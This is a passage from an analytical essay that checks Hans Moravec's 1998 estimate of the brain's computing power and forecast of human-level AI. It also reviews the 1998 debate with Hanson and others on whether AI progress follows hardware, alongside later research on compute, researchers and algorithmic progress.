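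Moravec gave a better justification about a year later in *Rise of the Robots*. He describes the retina as two centimetres across and says that only a tenth of a millimetre of its thickness processes images, while most of the rest senses light. He estimates that the image-processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, so he multiplies the retina's computing power by 75,000 and rounds the result up to 100 million MIPS.

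Leaving out the light sensors is fair, for the reason already given, but the weight is still too low. A disc two centimetres across and a tenth of a millimetre thick weighs about 0.03 grams. With the measured area, the circuitry weighs 0.11 grams, so the brain is only about 14,000 times heavier. The comparison is also inconsistent, because Moravec includes only the circuitry of the retina but the whole of the brain, including the long fibres that only carry signals between regions.

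The light sensors should also be excluded from the neuron count. The ratio of brain neurons to retinal neurons is 1,000 when they are included, and 5,000 with Moravec's lower count from 1984, which may exclude them. With the 1984 count, the ratios based on volume and neuron count differ by less than a factor of three, instead of the factor of 100 in 1998.

Carlsmith adds two more ways of scaling, by synapses and by energy use. Each ratio in the table is multiplied by the same 1,000 MIPS for the retina.

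| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Brain total, MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, as Moravec stated it in 1998 | 100,000 | 100 million |
| Volume, from the dimensions he gave | at least 30,000 | at least 30 million |
| Weight of circuitry, 1999 | 75,000 | 75 million |
| Volume, from the measured retina | 4,300 to 17,000 | 4 to 17 million |
| Weight of circuitry, from the measured area | 14,000 | 14 million |
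| Neurons, including light sensors | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Neurons, with the 1984 count | 5,000 | 5 million |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1 million | 100 million to 1 billion |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 million |

Only the ratio of synapses in the brain to synapses in the retina supports Moravec's figure of 100,000 without assuming too small a retina. That ratio depends on an estimate of about a billion synapses in the retina, which Carlsmith found in a book by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar but could not trace to an earlier source. The energy ratio is probably too low, because Sarpeshkar gives the retina an area of 2,500 square millimetres, more than the inner surface of a 22-millimetre eyeball. With the measured area, the ratio would be about 9,000.

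Most of the corrected totals are within a few-fold of 10 million MIPS, or 10^13 instructions per second, Moravec's estimate in *Mind Children*. The 1998 estimate is ten times higher, which is a small difference by the standards of this subject. But Moravec attributed the increase to switching from neuron count to volume, and with the correct retina size that switch would have changed the estimate very little.

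### Sandberg's objections

The journal put readers' comments online with Moravec's answers. *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998) includes a detailed criticism from Anders Sandberg, who with Nick Bostrom published the estimates for brain emulation ten years later.

Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample, because it is highly optimised and repeats much the same circuit. It also has to be a flat sheet, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing for its size. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He thought the bias could go either way. Because vision is so important to animals and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, it may have evolved to do more computing for its size than average brain tissue, which would make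 his estimate too high. Or better designs may have evolved in the rest of the brain, which doesn't need to be transparent, and his estimate would be too low.

This answer is candid, but it gives Moravec no reason to expect the true figure to be near his own. Carlsmith found several retina experts fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina, though he lists further differences between the retina and the brain, such as the retina's sparser connections and smaller capacity to change with experience.

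Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume, because the retina and the brain differ so much in structure. He preferred to count neurons. With 10^11 to 10^12 in the brain and 10^8 in the retina, he got a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 and concluded that Moravec's total "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small". That conclusion is backwards, because Sandberg's ratio is smaller than Moravec's and gives a total of only 1 to 10 million MIPS. By his count, Moravec's estimate was 10 to 100 times too large. Moravec did not point this out in his reply.

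Moravec defended his use of volume with an argument from evolution. Natural selection can as easily produce two small neurons as one neuron twice the size, since both require the same materials and energy. It should therefore maximise the computing done in each cubic millimetre, regardless of the number of cells. He added that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as much computing as fifty neurons with fifty synapses each.

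This is a good argument against counting neurons, but it doesn't favour volume over other measures. If metabolism is what limits the brain, energy use is a more direct measure, and Carlsmith's energy ratio is 4,000. The fifty-neuron example is about synapses rather than the space that parts of the brain take up. Some brain volume may also have evolved for other purposes, such as making room for thick fibres that carry signals quickly.

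Sandberg based his own estimate on the cortex rather than the retina. He assumed that the cortex's 30 billion cells are organised in columns of around 100 neurons, each column representing a single unit of thought, which gives roughly 10^8 columns. If each column connects to about 1% of the others, there are 10^8 × 10^8 × 0.01 = 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, or 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

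Moravec replied that counting switching events is not a very useful measure of computation, because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of useful work depending on how the parts are arranged. He wrote that "the final computation" matters, "not the fuss in doing it". He had counted switching events himself in the 1970s.

The spike rate is the weakest of Sandberg's numbers. He counts 10^14 links, which is also Moravec's figure for the number of synapses in the brain. If each link is a single synapse, it carries the spikes of one neuron, and an average of 100 a second is very high. At one spike a second, which is within the range of later estimates, the total falls to 10^14 instructions per second, the same as Moravec's estimate. This match isn't evidence that Moravec was right, since ten spikes a second would give ten times as much, but it shows that little of the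 hundredfold disagreement came from the choice between function and switching.

Another reader, Paul Hughes, wanted to raise the estimate at least a hundredfold to account for microtubules, protein tubes in the cell's internal skeleton that some people believe take part in thought. Moravec answered that his comparison starts from what a whole retina accomplishes, so it already includes whatever the cells use to accomplish it. Włodzisław Duch, who works on computational intelligence, remarked that microtubules occur in all complex cells and asked why, then, our minds depend so much on our brains. Moravec's answer is more useful because it applies to any newly discovered mechanism inside the cell, provided the mechanism is as active in the retina as elsewhere.

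### The memory check

Moravec offered two pieces of independent support for 100 million MIPS. The first starts from his observation that computers have always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. The first electronic computers had a few thousand bytes of memory and did a few thousand calculations a second, medium-sized computers of 1980 had a million of each, and the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s had a trillion of each.

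Moravec explained the pattern of about one megabyte of memory per MIPS by the time a computer takes to run through its memory once, which at that ratio is about a second. The first Macintosh, in 1984, had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, so it could run through its memory in a quarter of a second. People thought it very fast, but it could run only small programs. The last model with the same speed had four megabytes, which took eight seconds to run through, and it was intolerably slow. Customers kept the ratio near one by spending each extra dollar on speed or memory, whichever they were shorter of.

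Moravec then supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte. That comes to 100 million megabytes, the same number as his estimate in MIPS.

The agreement depends heavily on the assumption of one byte per synapse, which he introduced with the words "lets say". Sandberg thought that experience with models supported this assumption. But the weights in Izhikevich's simulation would have filled 10,000 terabytes, or 10^10 megabytes, which by the same reasoning would support Sandberg's figure of 10^10 MIPS. Even at one byte per synapse, the usual range of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives 100 million to a billion MIPS.

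It is also unclear why a brain should follow the rule of one megabyte per MIPS. No processor in the brain visits the synapses one after another, so a brain does nothing that corresponds to running once through its memory. Moravec himself listed machines that are exceptions, including audio processors and aircraft controllers, which have many MIPS per megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, which have many megabytes per MIPS. He suggested that computers roughly follow the rule because they have to work at the pace of their users. If so, a machine with a brain-sized memory needs a brain-sized speed only if it must think at human pace. That requirement is reasonable for a robot, but it gives at best a rough idea of how many MIPS are needed.

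Assuming one byte per synapse and one megabyte per MIPS is equivalent to allowing one instruction per second for each synapse, so the check is another way of scaling by synapses. It lends some support to a figure of 10^14 or more, rather than the 10^12 to 10^13 that come from neurons and measured volume, but that support depends on the guess that each synapse stores one byte.

### The chess check

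The second check used the chess machine Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so an ordinary computer would have had to run at 200 million × 16,000 = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second to match it. That is about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Nearly all of this computing power came from special chips that could only play chess. Deep Blue's general-purpose computing power was only about a thousand MIPS.

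Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, probably the best player ever, could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. On that assumption, Kasparov and Deep Blue used roughly equal computing power for chess, and their nearly equal play supports the figure of 100 million MIPS.

Deep Blue's computing power is uncertain by a small factor. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999), who designed the machine's 480 chess chips, estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do a chip's work on one position. At 200 million positions a second, that is up to 8 million MIPS, or about a twelfth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

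The efficiency is a far bigger problem, because nobody had measured it. If the brain had 1 million MIPS, as the neuron count suggests, Kasparov would have held his own against a machine with three times the power of his whole brain. This is plausible, since he looked at very few positions and chose them well. If the brain had Sandberg's 10^10 MIPS, his efficiency would have been about one part in 3,000, which is also plausible for an organ that did not evolve to play chess. Moravec had suggested in *Mind Children* that conscious thought has only a millionth of the brain's power, which would give a player who relied on it alone about 100 MIPS. He could reply that Kasparov had somehow recruited the rest of his brain, but then the efficiency could be almost anything.

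The check also assumes that speed determines playing strength. Hsu reports that Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games of their first match, in 1996, but that Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu concluded that speed alone had not been enough. His first priority for the 1997 chip was to fit in as much adjustable chess knowledge as possible, and speed came second.

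Better programs later needed much less speed. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 8 million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate. If a champion's brain works at one thirtieth efficiency, the same calculation would put the brain at 4 million MIPS. The brain had not changed in the nine years since Deep Blue's match, so the estimate depended partly on the quality of chess programs.

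### The thousand-dollar brain

Moravec's date depends on when he thought the hardware would be cheap enough. The biggest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to be more than powerful enough within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and their owners needed them for physical simulations. He saw no point in using one to develop a single artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". Bowden had made a similar argument on British television in 1962. Moravec thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, and he set the price of the "brain" at about $1,000.

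A thousand dollars is a very demanding criterion. In his exchange with the economist Hanson, Moravec assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, so a $100,000 computer that did a researcher's job would pay for itself in a year, apart from its running costs. He also assumed that computing power is proportional to price, so the $100,000 machine would arrive 6.6 doublings earlier than the $1,000 one.

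To find the date, Moravec plotted how many MIPS a thousand dollars had bought, using about 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. Between 1900 and 1940, mechanical and electromechanical calculators improved a thousandfold, which is a doubling every four years. From 1940 to 1980 the improvement was a millionfold, or a doubling every two years. In the 1980s the doubling time fell to 18 months, and by the late 1990s it seemed to be 12. His points therefore curved upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling would make a straight line.

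According to Moravec, AI and robotics programs in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS to run on. To reach 100 million MIPS, computers had to become 200,000 times faster, which takes about 17.6 doublings. The table shows when they would reach that speed at each of his three recent doubling times, and how the date changes if matching the brain takes less or more computing power than he estimated.

| Doubling time | 1 million MIPS (neuron count) | 10 million MIPS (*Mind Children*) | 100 million MIPS (Moravec, 1998) | 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg) |
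|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2009 | 2012 | 2016 | 2022 |
| 18 months | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2020 | 2027 | 2033 | 2047 |

With Moravec's figure for the brain, the choice of doubling time changes the forecast date by 17 years. With a doubling time of 18 months, the factor of 10,000 between the estimate from the neuron count and Sandberg's changes it by 20 years. A forecaster in 1998 therefore had nearly as much to gain from knowing how fast computers would improve as from knowing how much the brain computes.

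Moravec wrote that "at the present rate" suitable computers would appear in the 2020s. But he put the present rate at a doubling every year, which gives 2016. A date in the 2020s requires a doubling every 15 to 22 months. *Rise of the Robots* contains the same discrepancy. It states that power for a given price doubled each year in the 1990s, and a few lines later that a millionfold gap will take 30 or 40 years to close at the present pace. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, so he was allowing 18 to 24 months for each. He may have been leaving room for a slowdown, although he also wrote that the graph suggested further acceleration.

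The starting point of 500 MIPS was also a little generous, because it was the power available to researchers, whose machines may have cost more than $1,000. *Rise of the Robots* mentions an Apple laptop that achieved just over 500 MIPS and cost $1,600 in 1999. If $1,000 bought five-eighths of that power, the three dates become 2017, 2026 and 2036. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) puts personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993 and just over 100 in 1997, a doubling about every 14 months.

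Engineers in the industry were warning at the time that progress would soon stop. Moravec answered that they had given the same warning before. In the mid-1970s a chip held about ten thousand components, with details as small as three micrometres, barely larger than the wavelength of the light that printed them. Experienced engineers listed reasons why chips could not shrink much further. Manufacturers then switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered the voltages and improved the insulation, and progress sped up. In 1996, when details were approaching a tenth of a micrometre and a new factory was about to cost a billion dollars, articles were again predicting that progress would stop.

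Moravec thought existing techniques would last another decade and produce chips with over 100,000 MIPS. After that, he expected progress to come from components that use the wave behaviour of electrons and so work better as they get smaller. In 1998 these worked only at a few degrees above absolute zero, but he thought they would work at room temperature once engineers had shrunk them to about a hundredth of a micrometre.

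The history is a good reason not to trust a list of obstacles, but a weaker reason to expect any particular doubling time, which the forecast date depends on. Engineers could solve every problem on the 1996 list and still take two years for each doubling instead of one.

A reader, Dan Clemmensen, thought the wait might be unnecessary. He guessed that a $20 reprogrammable chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's special chips. Moravec had written that Deep Blue contained 256 of them, so an engineer could add 3 million MIPS to a desktop computer for less than $6,000 and reprogram the chips for tasks other than chess. If this had worked for any task, 100 million MIPS would have cost about $200,000 in 1998. Moravec accepted that special hardware sometimes helps, but said the advantage tends not to last because ordinary processors soon catch up. He also thought a universal computer might use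 ten or more times the resources of a machine built for one task, which suggests that the advantage could be large while it lasts.

### 10^12, 10^13 and 10^14

By 1998 Moravec had made three estimates of the brain's speed, each ten times the one before. He recalled in 2004 that he got 10^12 operations per second in the 1970s by counting switching operations, and 10^13 in *Mind Children* by starting from the retina's function and scaling up by neuron count. He reached 10^14 in *Robot* by scaling up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina.

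The forecast date for the $1,000 machine stayed at about 2030, the date given in *Mind Children*, although the estimate of the brain's computing power had risen from 10^13 to 10^14 instructions per second. On that book's price curve, the tenfold increase would have delayed the machine by five years, but data from the 1990s showed prices falling faster than before, which offset the delay.

Moravec recalled that his colleagues in the 1970s had found 10^12 instructions per second horribly pessimistic, since it meant their computers were a million times too slow. His 1998 estimate was a hundred times higher, and Sandberg and Hughes complained that it was too low.

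## Does AI advance at the speed of its computers? The 1998 debate

An estimate of the brain's computing power and a price curve give a date for the hardware, but not for the programs. In his 1998 paper, Moravec used the history of AI to support premise 3, that intelligence follows once the hardware is affordable. He claimed that AI machines tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. If so, the software needs no separate forecast. McCarthy had rejected this view in 1976, when he said that the field lacked ideas. In the online commentary, Hanson asked what exactly Moravec's claim meant and what would follow if it were true.

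### Vision, print and speech

Moravec matched levels of computing power to what vision programs could do with them.

| MIPS | Task | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or spot in live video | Thirty years of computer vision |
| 10 | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
| 100 | Follow a road | Long trips by Navlab, a self-driving vehicle |
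| 1,000 | Sense surroundings coarsely in three dimensions | Several stereo-vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

A computation that takes an hour at 10 MIPS takes 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS. The programs in the last row therefore pass McCarthy's 1976 test, in which a slow computer eventually gets the right answer. But researchers wrote these programs long before a robot could carry a computer fast enough to use them, so the software was ready before the hardware.

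Programs that read printed text developed similarly. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS. They relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of several thousand words, on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits.

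These cases suggest how faster hardware might produce better software. A 1-MIPS program has to use so little computation that somebody must craft it by hand. A 100-MIPS program weighs many hypotheses and has more settings than a programmer can adjust, so the computer learns the settings from examples, much as Good had hoped. Faster hardware does not supply these examples, though. Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers.

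None of this shows that computing power determined the rate of progress. Computers and vision programs both improved every year, so anything else that grew steadily, such as the number of researchers or the stock of published methods, would correlate with MIPS just as well. A period when researchers' computers did not get faster would help to separate the causes, and Moravec thought there had been one.

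### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

According to Moravec, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to AI programs stayed close to 1 MIPS. He blamed this mainly on funding.

In the thirty years to 1990, progress in hardware reached AI researchers almost entirely as lower prices, not as more computing power. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day, such as the IBM 704, which provided a good fraction of a MIPS. Their early programs for reasoning and translation disappointed the funders, but the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik in 1957, and the American government kept supporting AI moderately in case it suddenly succeeded. That support bought medium-sized machines of about the same power for a few million dollars. Military funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and laboratories used PDP-10s,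 which ran at just under 1 MIPS, for almost all of the 1970s. Funding returned in the early 1980s but was shared among more groups, many of which bought a $100,000 Vax that ran at 1 MIPS. By the middle of the decade a typical researcher had a $10,000 Sun-3 workstation, also at about 1 MIPS, and in 1990 a $1,000 personal computer was just as fast.

After 1990 AI researchers had no cheaper computers to switch to, and the power available to their programs rose to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Moravec thought this was why old ideas had begun to work. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS computer would have needed nearly five years.

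The freeze was probably less complete than he says. A PDP-10 served a whole laboratory, while the owner of a Sun-3 had 1 MIPS to themselves, so the computing power available to each person rose. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, quote an estimate that the computation used to train milestone AI systems doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010, which is a millionfold increase over thirty years. His claim and this estimate could both be true, because the estimate covers exceptional systems and counts total computation, which depends on running time as well as speed. A program that runs for a month uses 43,000 times as much computation as one that runs for a minute on the same machine.

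Researchers at the time did complain that computers were too slow. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* quotes a 1990 review in which Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that the limited speed of ordinary computers kept artificial neural networks small. The essay argues that many basic ideas could not be put to full use until computers improved. For example, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 how to predict the next piece of an English text from statistics, and Rosenblatt invented the perceptron in 1957.

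But ideas also advanced during the freeze. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, came into general use in the mid-1980s, when researchers' computers were no faster than they had been in the 1970s. If progress had depended only on computing power, there should have been almost none in those decades. Moravec argues more convincingly that researchers could not do much with such ideas until the 1990s.

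Moravec compared the rest of AI with chess. A winning chess machine is good advertising, so computer companies lent programmers their largest machines throughout the freeze. In forty years the programs went from playing terribly to beating the world champion, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. The contrast with the rest of AI suggests that progress depends on computing power, though chess is an unusually well-defined task.

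### Whose computer?

Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one that any AI researcher could use. If it depended on the largest, he argued, the 1-MIPS workstations were irrelevant, and Moravec needed to show that the best machines had not improved either. Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990. If progress depended on the typical computer, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers, and Hanson asked whether Moravec would recommend that.

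Moravec had tried a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors in 1992, but they communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it for his robot program. His desktop workstation had 20 MIPS, so two of them would have done as well. He added that AI researchers could not have afforded a serious supercomputer even by pooling the field's computer budgets for decades.

Moravec calculated that dismissing most researchers and giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have made each of those sites a hundred times more powerful, an advantage of about seven years. But he thought the political backlash would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the plan would still work by Moravec's logic, because a hundredth of the researchers with a tenth of the money would each have ten times as much computing power, a gain of more than three years at one doubling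 a year.

Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody gave a few researchers enormous computers overnight, but he maintained that computing power was the limit "under current circumstances". He expected commercial competition to find the best trade-off "between faster typewriters and more monkeys".

Hanson also doubted that the examples were representative. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing speed limited progress there. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. A list of the fields that need the most computing will naturally show that progress follows computing. Moravec repeated his view that most intelligence is unconscious, and said it needed terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second.

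Hanson asked whether the rule about faster hardware also applied to acquiring that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly. He wrote that bigger AI systems would need far more experimentation and data gathering than anyone had attempted, and he hoped that a robot industry would pay for it. He thus largely conceded that the rule did not apply, because data cannot be collected just by using a faster processor.

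### A thousand researchers or ten

Four days later Moravec sent Hanson a simple model. In it, a researcher and a computer with full support each cost $100,000 a year. The computer starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the power available for a given price doubles every year. The computer has to become a million times more powerful, which takes 20 doublings, so a thousand researchers with one computer each succeed in year 20. If the funder dismisses some researchers and gives their computers to the others, those who remain have enough computing power sooner.

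The last column below, which is not in his model, shows how much faster each person in a smaller team would have to make discoveries. It divides the researcher-years of the original plan (1,000 × 20 = 20,000) by those of each smaller team.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | AI arrives | Discoveries needed per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1× | Year 20 | 1× |
| 500 | 2× | Year 19 | 2.1× |
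| 125 | 8× | Year 17 | 9.4× |
| 10 | 100× | Year 14 | 143× |

Moravec left the dismissed researchers' salaries unspent. If the funder also spent that money on computers, the ten remaining researchers would have nearly 200 times the computing power instead of 100 times, and their hardware would be ready almost a year earlier.

All the dates depend on the smaller team still being able to make the necessary discoveries, and Moravec thought ten people could not. He wrote that many contributions depend on luck, and that luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets". This is a sensible answer to Hanson's proposal, but it weakens the original claim, because faster computers do not guarantee progress if it needs a certain number of attempts by a certain number of people.

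Hanson said that the model lacked a production function, a formula economists use to relate inputs to output. Here it would give the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and amount of MIPS. Anyone who also knew how many trials AI required could then work out the best plan. Hanson noted that if adding researchers never made each one less effective, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people as soon as the hardware became cheap enough.

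### The missing formula

Douglas and Verstyuk later proposed a production function for AI research:

output = *A* × computing^0.2 × researchers^0.8

The constant *A* stands for productivity. The two exponents come from the accounts of American research organisations, where pay makes up about 80% of the value produced. The formula fits the numbers of AI papers and patents, and several benchmark scores, reasonably well over five decades.

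Under this formula, Moravec's ten researchers would produce about a fortieth of the original output, because total computing stays the same while the number of researchers falls a hundredfold. Each remaining researcher would work 2.5 times as fast, but the plan requires 143 times as fast. Even halving the number of researchers would reduce output to 57%.

Yet the same formula makes computing the main source of progress, because computing power grew much faster than the number of researchers. If computing power doubles every two years, an exponent of 0.2 means that output doubles every ten years, as papers and patents did. Moravec could therefore be right that hardware drove most of the progress, but a funder would still be wrong to dismiss the researchers. The exponents are uncertain, however. They are based on how an organisation divides its income, which is indirect evidence of how much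 a supercomputer helps an AI researcher. Some benchmark scores also doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the number of papers.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing can replace researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two. An elasticity above 1 means a laboratory can make up for a shortage of either with more of the other, while zero means it needs both in fixed proportions. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw computing power, but −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted how many experiments on the scale of the newest models a laboratory could run. A few researchers with supercomputers might do very well if the first estimate is right, but the extra computing would be wasted if the second is.

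They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the years could overturn them. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the form of the production function Hanson asked for in 1998 is still not obvious, and they asked AI companies to publish the figures needed to measure parts of it.

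Evidence about individual researchers is no clearer. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers and found that those with more computing tended to get more citations. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers leading conferences on language processing and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Citations are also a poor measure of progress, and famous groups may attract both citations and computers.

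Meta has tried something close to Hanson's proposal. Fortune (2025) reports that its elite TBD Lab has about 50 members, and AI News quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calling "the most compute per researcher" a strategic advantage. But Meta has also offered multimillion-dollar contracts to recruit top researchers, which suggests that both computing and talent are in short supply.

### Mice, men and a crash programme

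Włodzisław Duch joined the discussion in April and was surprised that Moravec put so much emphasis on speed. The Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme of the 1980s, had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and not much had come of it. Duch listed problems he did not expect speed to solve, including representing complex knowledge and giving a machine common sense. He wrote that speed was necessary, but that a machine also needed the right structure.

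Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about a thousand times as large as a mouse's, but he estimated that the computers were a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. On his scale a mouse would have about 100,000 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS computer was much further below a mouse than a mouse was below a person. This is a good reason not to expect human intelligence from a 1-MIPS machine, but Duch had already agreed that speed was necessary. To answer him, Moravec needed to show that people would find the right structure once they had the speed.

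He relied on evolution for that, as he had in the 1970s. He thought engineers could retrace its small steps by trial and error while occasionally "peeking at the biological answers". He also pointed to robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were driving across the country by 1998. The robots are better evidence than the mouse, although driving also needs a lot of computing.

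Three days after Duch's message, David Villa asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a supercomputer to reproduce human intelligence. He argued that it would prove this was possible, and that if $20 million came close, $30 or $40 million might go beyond human level and produce a machine that could improve itself. On Moravec's figures these sums were much too small: if $20 million bought 3 million MIPS, the full 100 million MIPS would cost about $670 million. Moravec said that at least hundreds of millions of dollars would be needed, and that AI had no more chance of getting such an investment than atomic physics had before the Second World War. In the 1960s governments had spent heavily on machine translation and the management of nuclear war, but the gap in computing power was then too large for money to close.

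Moravec also thought waiting was the better strategy, because computing power grew exponentially with time but only linearly with money. Ten times the budget would save a little over three years. He was happy to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". He acknowledged that Microsoft or another company might give its researchers far more computing power, but not that companies might also increase their spending exponentially.

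### New chess programs on old computers

Researchers can separate the effects of hardware and ideas in chess by running a new program on an old computer or giving an old program more time. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength. In Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, it explained between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance.

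These percentages probably overstate hardware's contribution. Chess programmers found better methods over the same sixty years in which their computers got faster, and comparing playing strength with computing power counts the gains from those methods as gains from hardware. Hanson's complaint about the choice of fields also applies, since all five need a great deal of computing.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a 2021 blog post, tested the effect of better ideas more directly. It restricted Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, to fewer and fewer positions per move and compared the results with the speeds of older processors. On a 1997 home computer, Stockfish 8 would have played at about Kasparov's level. Programs of the time did not reach that level on home computers until about 2006. Better ideas therefore improved play about as much as ten years of hardware progress, and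 IBM would not have needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997 if its engineers had known how to write Stockfish.

This example strongly supports McCarthy's view, but finding such a program takes much more computing than running it. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of very fast games. By the benchmarks in the post, a good processor from 2021 runs the program about 560 times as fast as one from 1999, so tests that take a day in 2021 would have taken about a year and a half in 1999. Moravec had given the same reason for wanting a faster computer for the Cart.

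*The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025), a forum discussion, describes a match on 2020 hardware between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish that did not yet use neural networks. Fruit was given a thousand times as much time and still lost heavily. At one doubling every 18 months, hardware also becomes about a thousand times faster in fifteen years, so the new ideas improved play more than the new hardware did. More computing had helped Fruit's predecessors a great deal, but at this level it could not replace better methods.

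### Ideas that need large computers

The evidence from language models is equally mixed. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Computing explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The computation used to train the top model in their data grew about 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the computation that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell fifty-fold.

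This supports Moravec's claim that the best AI follows computing power, but not his assumption that falling prices would supply it. MIT FutureTech estimates that training a model on the scale of Claude Opus would have cost $12 billion in 2012 and costs $105 million in 2026, a 114-fold fall that amounts to a halving about every two years. At that rate, cheaper hardware explains only about a factor of two of the growth that Mertens and colleagues found. Most of the rest came from developers spending far more, which amounted to a privately funded version of Villa's crash programme.

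How much a new method helps can also depend on the size of the computer. An earlier estimate was that better methods made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations on small models and found that they accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Published results for other innovations accounted for less than another factor of ten.

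They attribute most of the missing gain to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the larger models of 2017 gives about 77 times. Their models were tiny by current standards, so the larger figures depend on the trend continuing. If it does, a researcher who thought of the transformer during the freeze would have seen little sign of how good it was. A 77-fold gain would also need both the idea and the computer, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

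Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, seems to show that developing new ideas takes much less hardware than this. He catalogued 36 innovations used in training two recent language models, and estimated that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. But eight H100s can together perform up to 8 × 10^15 operations per second, about 80 times Moravec's estimate for the human brain and eight billion times the speed of the 1-MIPS computers AI researchers used in 1990.

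## Later estimates of the brain's computing power

Eight H100s have more computing power than the human brain if Moravec's estimate for the brain is correct, but other writers' estimates range from about 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second. The highest of these is 10^12 times the lowest. If the price of computing falls by 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade, it would take nearly fifty years to fall by that factor.

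### Bostrom's two figures

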